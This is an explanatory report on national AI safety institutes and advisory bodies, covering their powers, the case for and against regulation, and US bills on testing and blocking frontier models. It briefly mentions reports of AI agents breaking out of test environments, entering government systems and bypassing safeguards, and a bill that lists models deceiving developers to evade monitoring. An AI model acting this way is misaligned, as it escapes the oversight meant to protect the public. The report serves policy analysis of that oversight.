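# Functions and powers of national AI safety institutes and advisory bodies

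## What these bodies are and what powers they hold

A national AI safety institute is a government technical body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten countries besides Britain that now have such a body. Institutes usually rely on developers agreeing to show them unreleased models, and almost no institute can order a company to do anything.

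The word "institute" covers any such body, whatever its official name. An advisory body is a committee or panel that gives a government expert advice and usually runs no tests of its own. One example is the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. President Trump has commissioned a report on AI risks from it, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A regulator is a public body with legal power to require, forbid or penalise conduct. The leading example for AI models is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

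Although these bodies are defined separately, the same person can work for more than one. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the British Prime Minister's Adviser on AI and chief technology officer of the UK institute. She then became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, a unit in the Prime Minister's office that steers AI strategy (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

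A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. "Covered frontier model" is a narrower American term for a model that the National Security Agency designates under Executive Order 14409 because of its advanced cyber capabilities. Pre-deployment evaluation is testing by outsiders before the developer releases a model. Under a voluntary agreement, a developer gives an institute access that no law requires. Safeguards are measures a developer adds to stop people misusing a model, such as training it to refuse requests for help with a weapon.

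### Why governments built them

In early 2023, governments had few independent ways to find out what a new model could do. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) date the rise of safety evaluation to late 2022 and early 2023, when companies and a few nonprofits did nearly all of it. They argue that independent evaluators alone could not keep up with industry. A government could add money, access to sensitive information from its own agencies, and some bargaining power with developers.

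Britain moved first, announcing a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 to concentrate government work on the most advanced models. It renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, then turned it into the AI Safety Institute, launched around the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The governments at Bletchley signed a declaration that defined "safety" for the new institutes. They were worried about deliberate misuse of highly capable models and failures to keep such models under control, above all in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also gave a reason to build technical staff rather than write rules straight away, saying the models' capabilities "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict".

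The United States announced its own institute the same month and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Japan followed in February 2024, after leading international talks on AI governance during its 2023 G7 presidency. Araujo and colleagues call these three the first wave. All three were technical government bodies with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI, and none had regulatory powers.

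Other governments borrowed parts of the model. Singapore made an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre, its national institute. Canada committed money in April 2024 and opened an institute that November, the same month as South Korea. France and India followed in January 2025. The EU's AI Office, launched in early 2024, instead originated in legislation that the Commission had proposed in 2021. It does much of what an institute does, including evaluating models and representing the EU in the international network of institutes, but it does so as a regulator.

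In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues thought a second wave of institutes might give innovation and the benefits of AI more emphasis alongside safety. They had in mind France, and also India, where discussion centred on health, education and agriculture. The clearest move in that direction instead came from the first wave, when the US government changed its own institute's role.

### What the institutes do

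Araujo and colleagues found three core functions in the first institutes: research, standards and cooperation.

The research is mostly empirical and meant to inform practical decisions. The British institute, for example, has worked on safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. Work on standards is meant to change what companies and agencies do. In July 2024 the US institute published draft guidance on misuse, which covered how a developer might list the most likely threats, set thresholds for unacceptable risk and protect a model from theft. The guidance was not binding, but similar technical work in the EU feeds into binding rules. To promote cooperation, the institutes connect governments, companies and researchers through joint projects, formal agreements between institutes and international meetings.

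Evaluation is part of the institutes' work on research, standards and cooperation. In an evaluation, testers give a model a series of tasks and record what it manages to do. In May 2024 the British institute described testing whether models could help someone carry out a cyber-attack, whether they could supply expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, whether they could act on their own in ways that would be hard to control, and whether users could get around their safeguards. Such tests give researchers a repeatable measurement of a dangerous capability. Once other people can repeat the measurement, it can serve as a benchmark in a standard, with an agreed response if a model exceeds a set threshold. Two governments that run the same test can also compare results, which is why Araujo and colleagues describe evaluations as a shared language for cooperation.

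Inspect, a framework for running evaluations, shows how the institutes' work on research, standards and cooperation overlaps. The British institute built it as research infrastructure and released it as open source. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use it, and sharing it makes it easier for institutes to work together. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it could become the industry's standard tool.

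The institutes always differed in how much of this work they did. In 2024, only the British institute had published substantial evaluations. The Japanese institute said it would do no research and development of its own and planned to use its partners' methods.

### What the renamings changed

Araujo and colleagues also recorded complaints about the first wave of institutes. Some critics thought they were too specialised and neglected either national competitiveness or fairness and bias. Others thought they duplicated the work of existing standards bodies or were too close to industry. In 2025 the British and American governments both renamed their institutes and responded to the complaint about specialisation in opposite ways.

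In February 2025 the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI). Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told the UK Parliament that the new name better matched what the team had always done. He said its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias, which his department dealt with elsewhere. AISI was to concentrate on serious risks with security implications. Kyle's claim of continuity holds up fairly well, since the tests described in May 2024 already covered cyber-attacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous action and weak safeguards. The one clear addition was a criminal misuse team. Its subjects include ways to stop offenders using AI to make child sexual abuse images, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*.

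"Security" still includes the risk of systems escaping control. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government had AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which carry out complex tasks with little supervision. Ministers were also considering whether cyber-security law should cover loss of control.

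The US AI Safety Institute changed more. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to part of the new task list reproduced by SSTI, a US nonprofit that follows science and innovation policy, CAISI was to be industry's main point of contact in government for testing, help industry write voluntary standards, and evaluate models under voluntary agreements. Those evaluations were to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The earlier institute had planned work on "both near and long-term AI safety challenges" and had listed detecting synthetic content among its research subjects.

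The center's other listed duties concern competition between states. It compares American systems with those of adversaries, checks the adversaries' systems for hidden vulnerabilities and foreign influence, and represents the United States against foreign regulation that the US government considers burdensome. The US government thus added a commercial and diplomatic mission to the center's testing, while the British government narrowed its institute's subject.

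CAISI has since changed its name again. In September 2026 President Trump made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, as Compton reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). By early November, probably because of this order, the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The mandate on NIST's web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is close to the 2025 text with "SI" in place of "AI". CAISI remains the more useful label because it is the name on most of the center's published work.

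None of these changes gave either body any legal power over a company.

### A scale of powers

Public bodies can act on an AI developer in seven main ways, listed here from the lightest to the heaviest.

1. Ask: request information or access, which the developer may refuse.
2. Publish: make findings, warnings or guidance public.
3. Require information: make the developer hand over documents or answer questions.
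4. Inspect: examine or test the model whether or not the developer agrees.
5. Order changes: make the developer alter the model, its safeguards or its working practices.
6. Block or withdraw: stop a release, or take a model off the market.
7. Fine: impose a financial penalty.

Compulsory power is the legal authority to make a company hand over information, give access, or change or withdraw a model. It starts at "require information". The powers are ordered only roughly by severity. For example, a large company might prefer a fine to losing its best product for a month. Fines exist partly to make the other powers credible.

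A government's request can still influence developers. Araujo and colleagues think official status probably helped the first institutes negotiate access, because companies that refused could expect tougher rules later. But access still depends on the developer's willingness. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading developers to hold new models back from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and 17 days passed before access resumed. AISI had no legal power to insist on access, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only legislation could give it that power.

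An institute can test an open-weight model and publish the results without the developer's cooperation, because anyone can download the numerical parameters that make the model work. Several of CAISI's public assessments cover such models, including the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. The AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models recently performed as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

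A body, or the officials above it, can also reverse a decision to publish. The Associated Press reported in November 2026, in a story carried by ABC News, that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and that members of Congress had begun asking why in August. The halt was either partial or temporary, because NIST lists guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training and evaluation that the center issued under its newest name. The scale records only what a body is allowed to publish, not what it publishes.

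The compulsory powers can be compared with car safety regulation, as the Associated Press report also does. The US road safety agency crash-tests cars, shares the results and sets national standards that manufacturers must meet. CAISI's tests are not backed by mandatory standards. The AI Office is much closer to the road safety agency, because the EU AI Act gives the Commission powers ranging from requiring information to imposing fines.

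### The main bodies in late 2026

AISI is probably now part of the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government that supports the Prime Minister, though official pages disagree. For most of its life it belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet of 22 July 2026, ministers announced that they would split that department's work among others and that AISI "will move to the Cabinet Office", but gave no date for the transfer. The Cabinet Office led the October announcement on AI risks and issued it jointly with AISI. Yet the web page carrying de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 30 November, still had a footer placing AISI in the old department, apparently because the paperwork or the website had not been updated.

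Although CAISI sits within a century-old agency, it exists by executive decision rather than by statute, and two such decisions have already changed its name. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the center into law and authorise its funding.

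The British and American entries in the table below are current as of autumn 2026. The Japanese and Singaporean entries rest mainly on the 2024 survey by Araujo and colleagues. The bodies listed for Canada, South Korea, India, France and China opened between November 2024 and February 2025, and details of their work may have changed since. The last column rates the body itself, not its government.

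| Body | Parent | Legal basis | Main work | Highest power held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute (AISI) | Cabinet Office (move from the science department announced July 2026) | Ministerial decision; no statute | Testing frontier models and safeguards; risk research | Publish |
| US: CAISI, now officially CAISSI | NIST, Department of Commerce | Executive decision; no statute of its own as of June 2026 | Unclassified national-security evaluations; voluntary standards; assessing foreign models | Publish |
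| EU: AI Office | European Commission | Commission decision; powers under the EU AI Act | Enforcing rules on general-purpose models; codes of practice; evaluations | Fine |
| Japan: AI safety institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency, Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry | Government decision | Surveys, evaluation methods and guidance | Publish |
| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre | Nanyang Technological University, with government backing | Government designation, 2024 | Research | Publish |
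| Canada: Canadian AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Government programme | Research and evaluations | Publish |
| South Korea: AI safety institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, Ministry of Science and ICT | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Evaluations and research | Publish |
| India: IndiaAI Safety Institute | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Government programme (IndiaAI Mission) | Research through partner institutions | Publish |
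| France: national institute for AI evaluation and security (INESIA) | Prime Minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | Government decision; no separate legal entity | Coordinating evaluation work by existing public bodies | Publish |
| China: AI Safety and Development Association | None; an association of research institutions | No statute | Research exchange and representation abroad | Publish |

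Nine of the ten bodies have no powers beyond publishing. Establishing a body in statute does not by itself change this. South Korea's AI Basic Act, for example, provides for the country's institute but gives enforcement to the ministry.

China's body is the least like a national AI safety institute. Araujo and colleagues hesitated to count an earlier grouping, the Chinese AI Safety Network, as an institute because the government seemed to have little part in it and its member organisations might have done the same work anyway. The association that appeared in February 2025 is closer to the institutes in other countries, but it is still a coalition of research bodies rather than part of the state. The Cyberspace Administration holds compulsory power over AI services in China, and requires providers of public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register before they launch.

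## The case for institutes that test and advise but do not regulate

Britain deliberately gave its institute no regulatory powers. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's founding paper, which ministers put before Parliament, states that the institute "is not a regulator". The institute would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for a developer's decision to release a model.

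Ministers were mainly comparing the institute with companies testing their own models. The department noted that no outsider could verify the results of those tests. Rishi Sunak, who created the institute as prime minister, still made this case in an interview for The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), saying that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework." Testing by a public body answers that complaint even if the body has no power to punish anyone. Supporters of the British design give four reasons for withholding that power.

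### Companies tell more to a body that cannot punish them

The argument runs as follows:

1. A developer knows things about its model that an outsider cannot easily find out, such as how it trained the model and where the safeguards failed in private tests.
2. It will share more of this with a body that cannot use the information to impose a penalty.
3. An institute without powers will therefore learn more than a regulator would.

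Suppose a company discovers two weeks before a launch that a simple trick defeats its model's safeguards. If it tells an institute, it gets skilled help fixing them. A regulator might offer the same help, but the company's lawyers would first want to know whether the admission could lead to a fine.

British officials describe their arrangement in similar terms. According to its founding paper, the institute could act as a "trusted intermediary" because developers had no clear channel for passing information to government, and competition law and intellectual property concerns limited what they could tell each other. The AI Security Institute (AISI) now credits close collaboration with companies for its "privileged access" to their development approaches. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told Parliament in October 2025 that AISI worked "in voluntary collaboration" with leading developers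 and had tested more than 30 models (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In remarks reported by Computer Weekly, he said the purpose was to find and fix vulnerabilities before systems are widely used. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment evaluations.

The Tony Blair Institute consulted companies, academics and civil society groups for *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024). It concluded that AISI "should not become a regulator", because this would undermine the trust behind AISI's productive relationship with industry.

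The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee agrees in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation has made AISI's work possible, but doubts that it is enough. The committee wrote that cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the public and company assessments of a model's safety differ. The 17-day interruption of autumn 2026 adds another worry, because AISI's inability to punish the companies did not protect it from White House pressure.

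The argument also leaves out the government's power to legislate. If companies cooperate partly for fear of tougher rules, as Araujo and colleagues suspect, a minister who promised never to legislate would weaken AISI's access. Companies' openness also depends on where their information goes next. The Tony Blair Institute wants AISI to share relevant findings with sector regulators, which could use them to hold developers to their safety commitments. A company that expects this has reason to be careful about what it tells AISI, even though AISI cannot fine it.

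None of these supporters compares what developers disclose voluntarily with what they would disclose under a legal duty, and the point cannot be settled without that comparison.

### Rules written before the science is ready

Researchers are still working out how to measure dangerous capabilities, and a test is hard to change once Parliament has written it into law. A law passed too early could therefore make developers pass tests that soon measure the wrong thing. For example, a 2023 statute might have required a written chemistry test, which a model could pass while still being able to carry out a long cyber-attack with little supervision.

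The British founding paper therefore called better understanding the "first step", which would "then inform our regulatory framework". It also acknowledged that evaluations might not reveal everything a model could do or show that its safeguards worked.

The American standards agency, NIST, was similarly cautious in a 2024 plan quoted by Araujo and colleagues. It thought some testing methods, including red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to make it misbehave, might need more work before anyone could standardise them. In *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, Ilott and Leung, who then led AISI, wanted governments to agree in advance which harms concerned them and which detection methods were valid, so that countries could respond quickly if the risks grew.

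All this is a good argument against writing test scores into a statute, but a much weaker one against legislating at all. The Tony Blair Institute suggests that Parliament could set general principles and leave thresholds, evaluation metrics and reporting formats to expert bodies that can revise them. Some powers don't depend on settled science. A developer can report that a model broke out of its test environment, or hand the model over for examination, before anyone agrees on the right benchmark. That access would also help researchers improve the tests.

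Supporters rarely say when tests would be ready to support legislation. The founding paper expected evidence to inform later rules. Three years later, the Commons committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. Anyone who wants to wait longer has to show that current tests are too unreliable to support any useful legal duty, or that lawmakers could not update the rules as the tests improve.

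### Months against years

Britain's experience supports the claim that a technical body can start quickly. Ministers launched an institute about seven months after announcing a taskforce. By the Seoul summit in May 2024, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers and was publishing its first test results, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*.

Legislation has been slower. The EU's AI Act took three years to go from proposal to enactment in 2024, and its obligations were to take effect over the next three. The British government was drafting an AI bill in September 2024, but Britain still had no such law in November 2026.

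The institutes' speed is probably due partly to their lack of powers. Araujo and colleagues describe the first ones as small, expert and free of the complicated procedures that matter more when an agency allocates money or must show that its decisions are fair. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) also cautiously links light bureaucracy to little regulatory authority. Staying out of regulation also spared the institutes some political disputes.

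Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, used history to argue that governments need expert institutions as well as laws. He recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The government created an inspectorate in 1833, at first with four inspectors for thousands of mills. But this example supports his critics at least as much, because the inspectors had laws to enforce and AISI, despite its expertise, has no equivalent law.

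Speed is only a reason to set up an institute before a regulator. Ministers can open an institute while they prepare legislation, and Britain's delay in legislating may owe as much to political reluctance as to the time that lawmaking takes. A body that ministers create quickly is also easy for their successors to change. The Tony Blair Institute therefore wanted to put AISI into statute, though still without regulatory powers. It cited the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an earlier British body that it believes became less effective because the government never made it independent as planned.

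### Keeping the tester apart from the enforcer

A regulator that tests AI models has a stake in the results. A serious fault can justify a penalty it already wants to impose, and a fault in a model it has already cleared would embarrass it. Companies will also contest any finding that could cost them money. An institute that only tests and advises faces less of this pressure, so companies and the public should find its results easier to believe.

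The Tony Blair Institute compares AISI with NIST and Britain's National Physical Laboratory, technical bodies that earn respect through their expertise and do not regulate. It also suggests copying the National Data Guardian, which is legally independent of the British health department and only produces guidance, while the Information Commissioner's Office holds the regulatory powers. Araujo and colleagues favour a similar division, in which institutes develop the science and advise the agencies that regulate. *AISIs’ Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) summarises an expert workshop that discussed coordination with regulators, among other subjects.

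The Data Guardian can leave enforcement to the Information Commissioner, but AISI has no equivalent partner for frontier models. If AISI is kept out of enforcement because another body should do it, Britain needs such a body.

Staying out of enforcement also does not make a tester independent of industry. An institute that needs a company's permission to test its next model has a reason to be lenient about the current one. Araujo and colleagues report this worry about regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees. They also report a concern that voluntary arrangements may make governments less willing to adopt effective rules. As protection, they suggest that institutes be transparent and leave regulation to other agencies.

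They still see advantages in combining the two jobs. A regulator with its own technical experts might write better rules, and outside experts might find it easier to contribute. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to turn AISI into an independent regulator. Separation can also make it harder to share information. Araujo and colleagues ask how countries would share what they know about models' capabilities when one institute only does research and another is part of a regulator.

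The case for separation therefore holds only if people trust findings more when the tester cannot punish anyone, and if testers who depend on companies' goodwill are still willing to report bad news. The comparisons with NIST and the Data Guardian make the first condition plausible but offer little evidence for the second, because neither body is much like an institute that asks a handful of companies for their unreleased products.

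### First step or substitute

People who accept all these arguments can still disagree about binding rules. Some want an institute now and binding rules later, while others hope that a good institute, with voluntary standards, will make such rules unnecessary.

The Tony Blair Institute belongs to the first group. In its paper, the institute accepted that Britain might eventually need a new regulator for frontier AI, but left open whether Parliament should create one soon or in a later bill, perhaps giving ministers interim powers. It also asked the government to publish a clear timeline, which would make it harder to stop after the first step.

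The Commerce Department's 2025 instructions to CAISI, which favour voluntary standards and oppose burdensome regulation abroad, are closer to the second position. Araujo and colleagues report that some American interest groups go further and object to the focus on safety itself, because they fear that limits on industry would hurt the United States in its competition with China.

British ministers have moved between the two positions. The founding paper of 2023 described a first step. In July 2025, an MP asked whether AISI would get statutory powers, and the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Under that approach, a medical regulator would oversee a diagnostic tool. That October another minister, Baroness Lloyd, answered a question about binding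 regulatory functions by describing AISI's research, as Parallel Parliament also recorded. By May 2026 Narayan was describing a policy that did not include a new frontier regulator. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* quotes him listing expertise in government, a wider industry of firms that check AI systems, and regulation at the point of use.

Regulating AI at the point of use leaves a gap that the Tony Blair Institute had already identified. A general-purpose model can create public safety risks outside any single sector, such as helping someone attack computer networks, and no medical or financial regulator is responsible for checking the model before release.

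Narayan (2026) wrote to the Commons committee in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In his October speech he promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but he has not said what would make a law necessary, so the promise commits him to very little.

Immature science and slow legislation are temporary problems, so they can justify delaying rules but not forgoing them permanently. Openness and credibility may be lasting reasons to deny an institute regulatory powers, but a separate regulator could hold those powers. Supporters of institutes as a permanent substitute for regulation must also argue that binding rules would do more harm than they prevent.

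The case for an institute without regulatory powers depends heavily on how dangerous the models are. In 2024 the Tony Blair Institute judged that frontier systems posed limited cyber, biological and national-security risks, which did not yet justify restrictive regulation. By November 2026 the Commons committee was citing AI agents that had broken out of test environments, entered government systems and bypassed safeguards. The US government had begun to reconsider its position by May 2026, when The Star reported that the Trump administration was weighing rules for vetting models, with some similarities to the British approach.

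## The case for putting legal powers behind the testing

Under voluntary testing, the developer decides whether to give an institute access to a new model, which version to provide and how long the testers may have it. If the testers ask for three weeks and the company offers four days because it has a launch date to keep, they can accept the four days or do no testing. If they then find that the model will plan a cyber-attack for anyone who rewords the request, the company can fix the fault, dispute the finding or launch anyway. Where no law covers the subject, it faces no penalty for any of these choices.

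A tester without legal powers needs the company's permission to run a test and then relies on others choosing to act on the results. CAISI has strong technical staff, but according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, nobody in the US government or at the companies is "legally obliged to listen to them". CAISI seems to have tested one of the Anthropic models that the Commerce Department forced off the market in June 2026, but Transformer found little sign that the test results affected the decision.

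Hiring private testers does not remove the dependence on developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on the companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies pick. This is overstated, because government institutes also test models, but those institutes depend on the developers too.

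The argument applies even if today's leading companies behave well. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, California senator Schiff (2026) welcomed the biggest developers' calls for regulation and liked the idea of independent monitors working inside them. He still wanted a law requiring every company to accept monitors. Under a voluntary scheme, any company can decline to join, including a new competitor. How much a law would add in practice depends on how often companies refuse or stall, which the argument from dependence cannot establish by itself.

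### A statute, a right of access and a power to block

People who want to strengthen an institute may have any of three quite different laws in mind.

The mildest proposal is to establish the institute in statute. Parliament or Congress names the body, lists its duties and authorises its budget, so that a new minister cannot abolish it by announcement. Representative Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act would do this for CAISI. Transformer reports that the bill would authorise $20 million, compared with about $15 million in 2026, and require a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST or gain more authority. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expected CAISI to do much the same work under the bill, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". Companies could still refuse to show CAISI their models.

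A legal right of access addresses the risk that developers refuse to cooperate with evaluators. The weakest version only lets evaluators ask for information. A bill from the Office of Rep. Whitesides would authorise federal evaluators to request a developer's internal figures on how much of its AI research is now done by AI systems, including work that no human reviewed. That power adds little unless the developer must answer. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025, is much stronger. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, developers of the largest models would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. They could not deploy a model until they complied, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day.

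U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would ban deployment by companies that don't cooperate with testing. Under that rule alone, a company that handed everything over could release a model that had done badly in the tests. The bill's stated purpose is to give Congress empirical data on which to base later regulation. It sets no pass mark, so it can take effect before the science is settled.

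An institute with legal powers could obtain a model's weights, logs and training records without relying on the company's goodwill. The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists events it treats as critical safety incidents, including theft of a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. Companies have strong reasons to keep such events quiet, so voluntary disclosure is a poor way to learn about them. Compulsion is more likely to discourage informal remarks, such as an engineer's admission that a safeguard has always seemed shaky. A legislature could limit this effect by punishing concealment and protecting companies that report their own faults, but some of it would probably remain because lawyers would start to care about what engineers write down.

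Blocking a model's release is a far greater responsibility for a government than getting access to test it. An official has to decide whether the evidence meets some standard of proof, and answer for mistakes. Wrongly blocking a model deprives its developer of sales and its users of its benefits, while wrongly clearing one may allow the harm the tests were meant to prevent. That official need not work for the testing body, so a country can give its institute access to models and leave the blocking to a regulator.

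### Four American proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills on frontier AI in Congress in early December 2026. Anthropic had been privately circulating a fourth text, and none of the four was law. All three congressional bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ on who does the testing and who has to prove what.

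Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It relies on private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to judge developers' safety work. Under the July text, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license these organisations, which would examine the very largest developers' plans for managing catastrophic risk and how well the developers' practices control it. The text defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyber-attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

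A developer meets the standard for passing if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A very useful model can therefore pass with more risk than a mediocre one, and a verifier has to estimate both the benefits and the risk.

The June forerunner of the bill, the Great American AI Act, would have let a state or federal attorney general ask a court to block a model that a verifier thought too dangerous, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. The sponsors' July text would give the Commerce Secretary direct power to act. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* describes emergency orders that could suspend or restrict a model's use even inside the company that built it. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, stresses that Commerce would act only on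 an imminent catastrophic risk. That limit may be looser than it sounds, because the July text defines such a risk as "present or impending", and a risk can be present long before any harm is close.

The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to write the main rules, and large developers would have about a year to publish their safety frameworks and hire auditors. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Hashim and colleagues note that the new version sets no binding federal safety standards.

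Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, also uses independent verifiers but reverses the default by requiring developers of advanced models to get approval before release. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls that practice a de facto licensing system. The government has not published the framework behind it, and outsiders cannot tell which models it covers. A licensing statute would at least give developers and the public published rules.

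Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. It is the only one of the three proposals with a formal Republican backer. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them, internally or to the public. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also make a developer limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and keep a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. These powers would effectively make CAISI a regulator. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Courts would apply this liability after harm occurred, and it would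 not depend on government testing.

Politico published Anthropic's draft bill in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators would not need a licence and that the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill then before Congress.

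| | FRONTIER Act (details from the July text) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Licensed private verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies | Evaluators without a licence |
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Federal government, which must approve each release | Commerce Secretary | A court |
| What the government can stop | Release and internal use | Release | Release; emergency orders can halt a model | A model, if the court agrees |
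| On what proof | Imminent catastrophic risk | The developer must win approval | Unacceptable danger; for emergency orders, a serious and immediate danger | Imminent catastrophic risk, which the government must show |
| Status and start | Main rules 180 days after enactment; company duties after about a year | Introduced 3 December 2026 | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months | Private draft; Anthropic promised in October to rewrite part of it |

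The proposals differ most over a model whose test results are unclear. Suppose evaluators find that a model sometimes gives useful help with a biological weapon, but cannot tell whether a novice could go on to build one. Under the MONITOR Act, the model stays unreleased until the government is satisfied. Under Anthropic's draft, it goes on sale unless the government can persuade a judge that catastrophe is imminent, which it probably could not do with such evidence. The government would face a similar difficulty in using the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, though it would not need a judge's approval at the outset. The SAFE AI Act leaves the decision to the Commerce Secretary, who could act on a lower standard than imminence. If unclear results are common, the burden of proof matters more than who does the testing.

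### Rules that take years to arrive

Congress is slow even when its members agree that it should act. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Even if the next Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in its first month, most of the act would not take effect until the middle of 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem.

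The drafters partly address this by bringing in the emergency power early. But a Commerce Secretary needs evidence to issue an emergency order. If the embedded evaluators arrive only with the later measures, that evidence would have to come from companies' own reports or voluntary tests for those 18 months, so the government would depend on developers to learn when to use its power to block. A bill that introduced the right of access first would avoid this.

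Supporters of the FRONTIER Act would address slowness differently. The Foundation for American Innovation likes the bill because it licenses verifiers and leaves technical standards out of the statute, so methods can change without a new law. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) made a similar case for the June version, describing private organisations as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". According to the Washington Examiner article, simply paying CAISI to run the tests wouldn't be enough, because the tests don't exist yet and somebody has to develop them quickly.

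The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) starts from the same premise but reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It examines a federal framework proposed by OpenAI, in which the most important duties, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. Licensing has the same problem. Before granting a licence under the July text, the Under Secretary must find that every element of a verifier's plan is adequate to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and cannot do so with much confidence without knowing what a good test looks like. The government needs its own experts under either design, which is a reason to build up CAISI whatever Congress decides about verifiers.

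### Who the testers work for

Regulatory capture is a danger whether or not an institute has legal powers. An institute with a right of access no longer has to please a company to see its next model, but a power to block a release gives the company far more reason to lobby the people who hold it.

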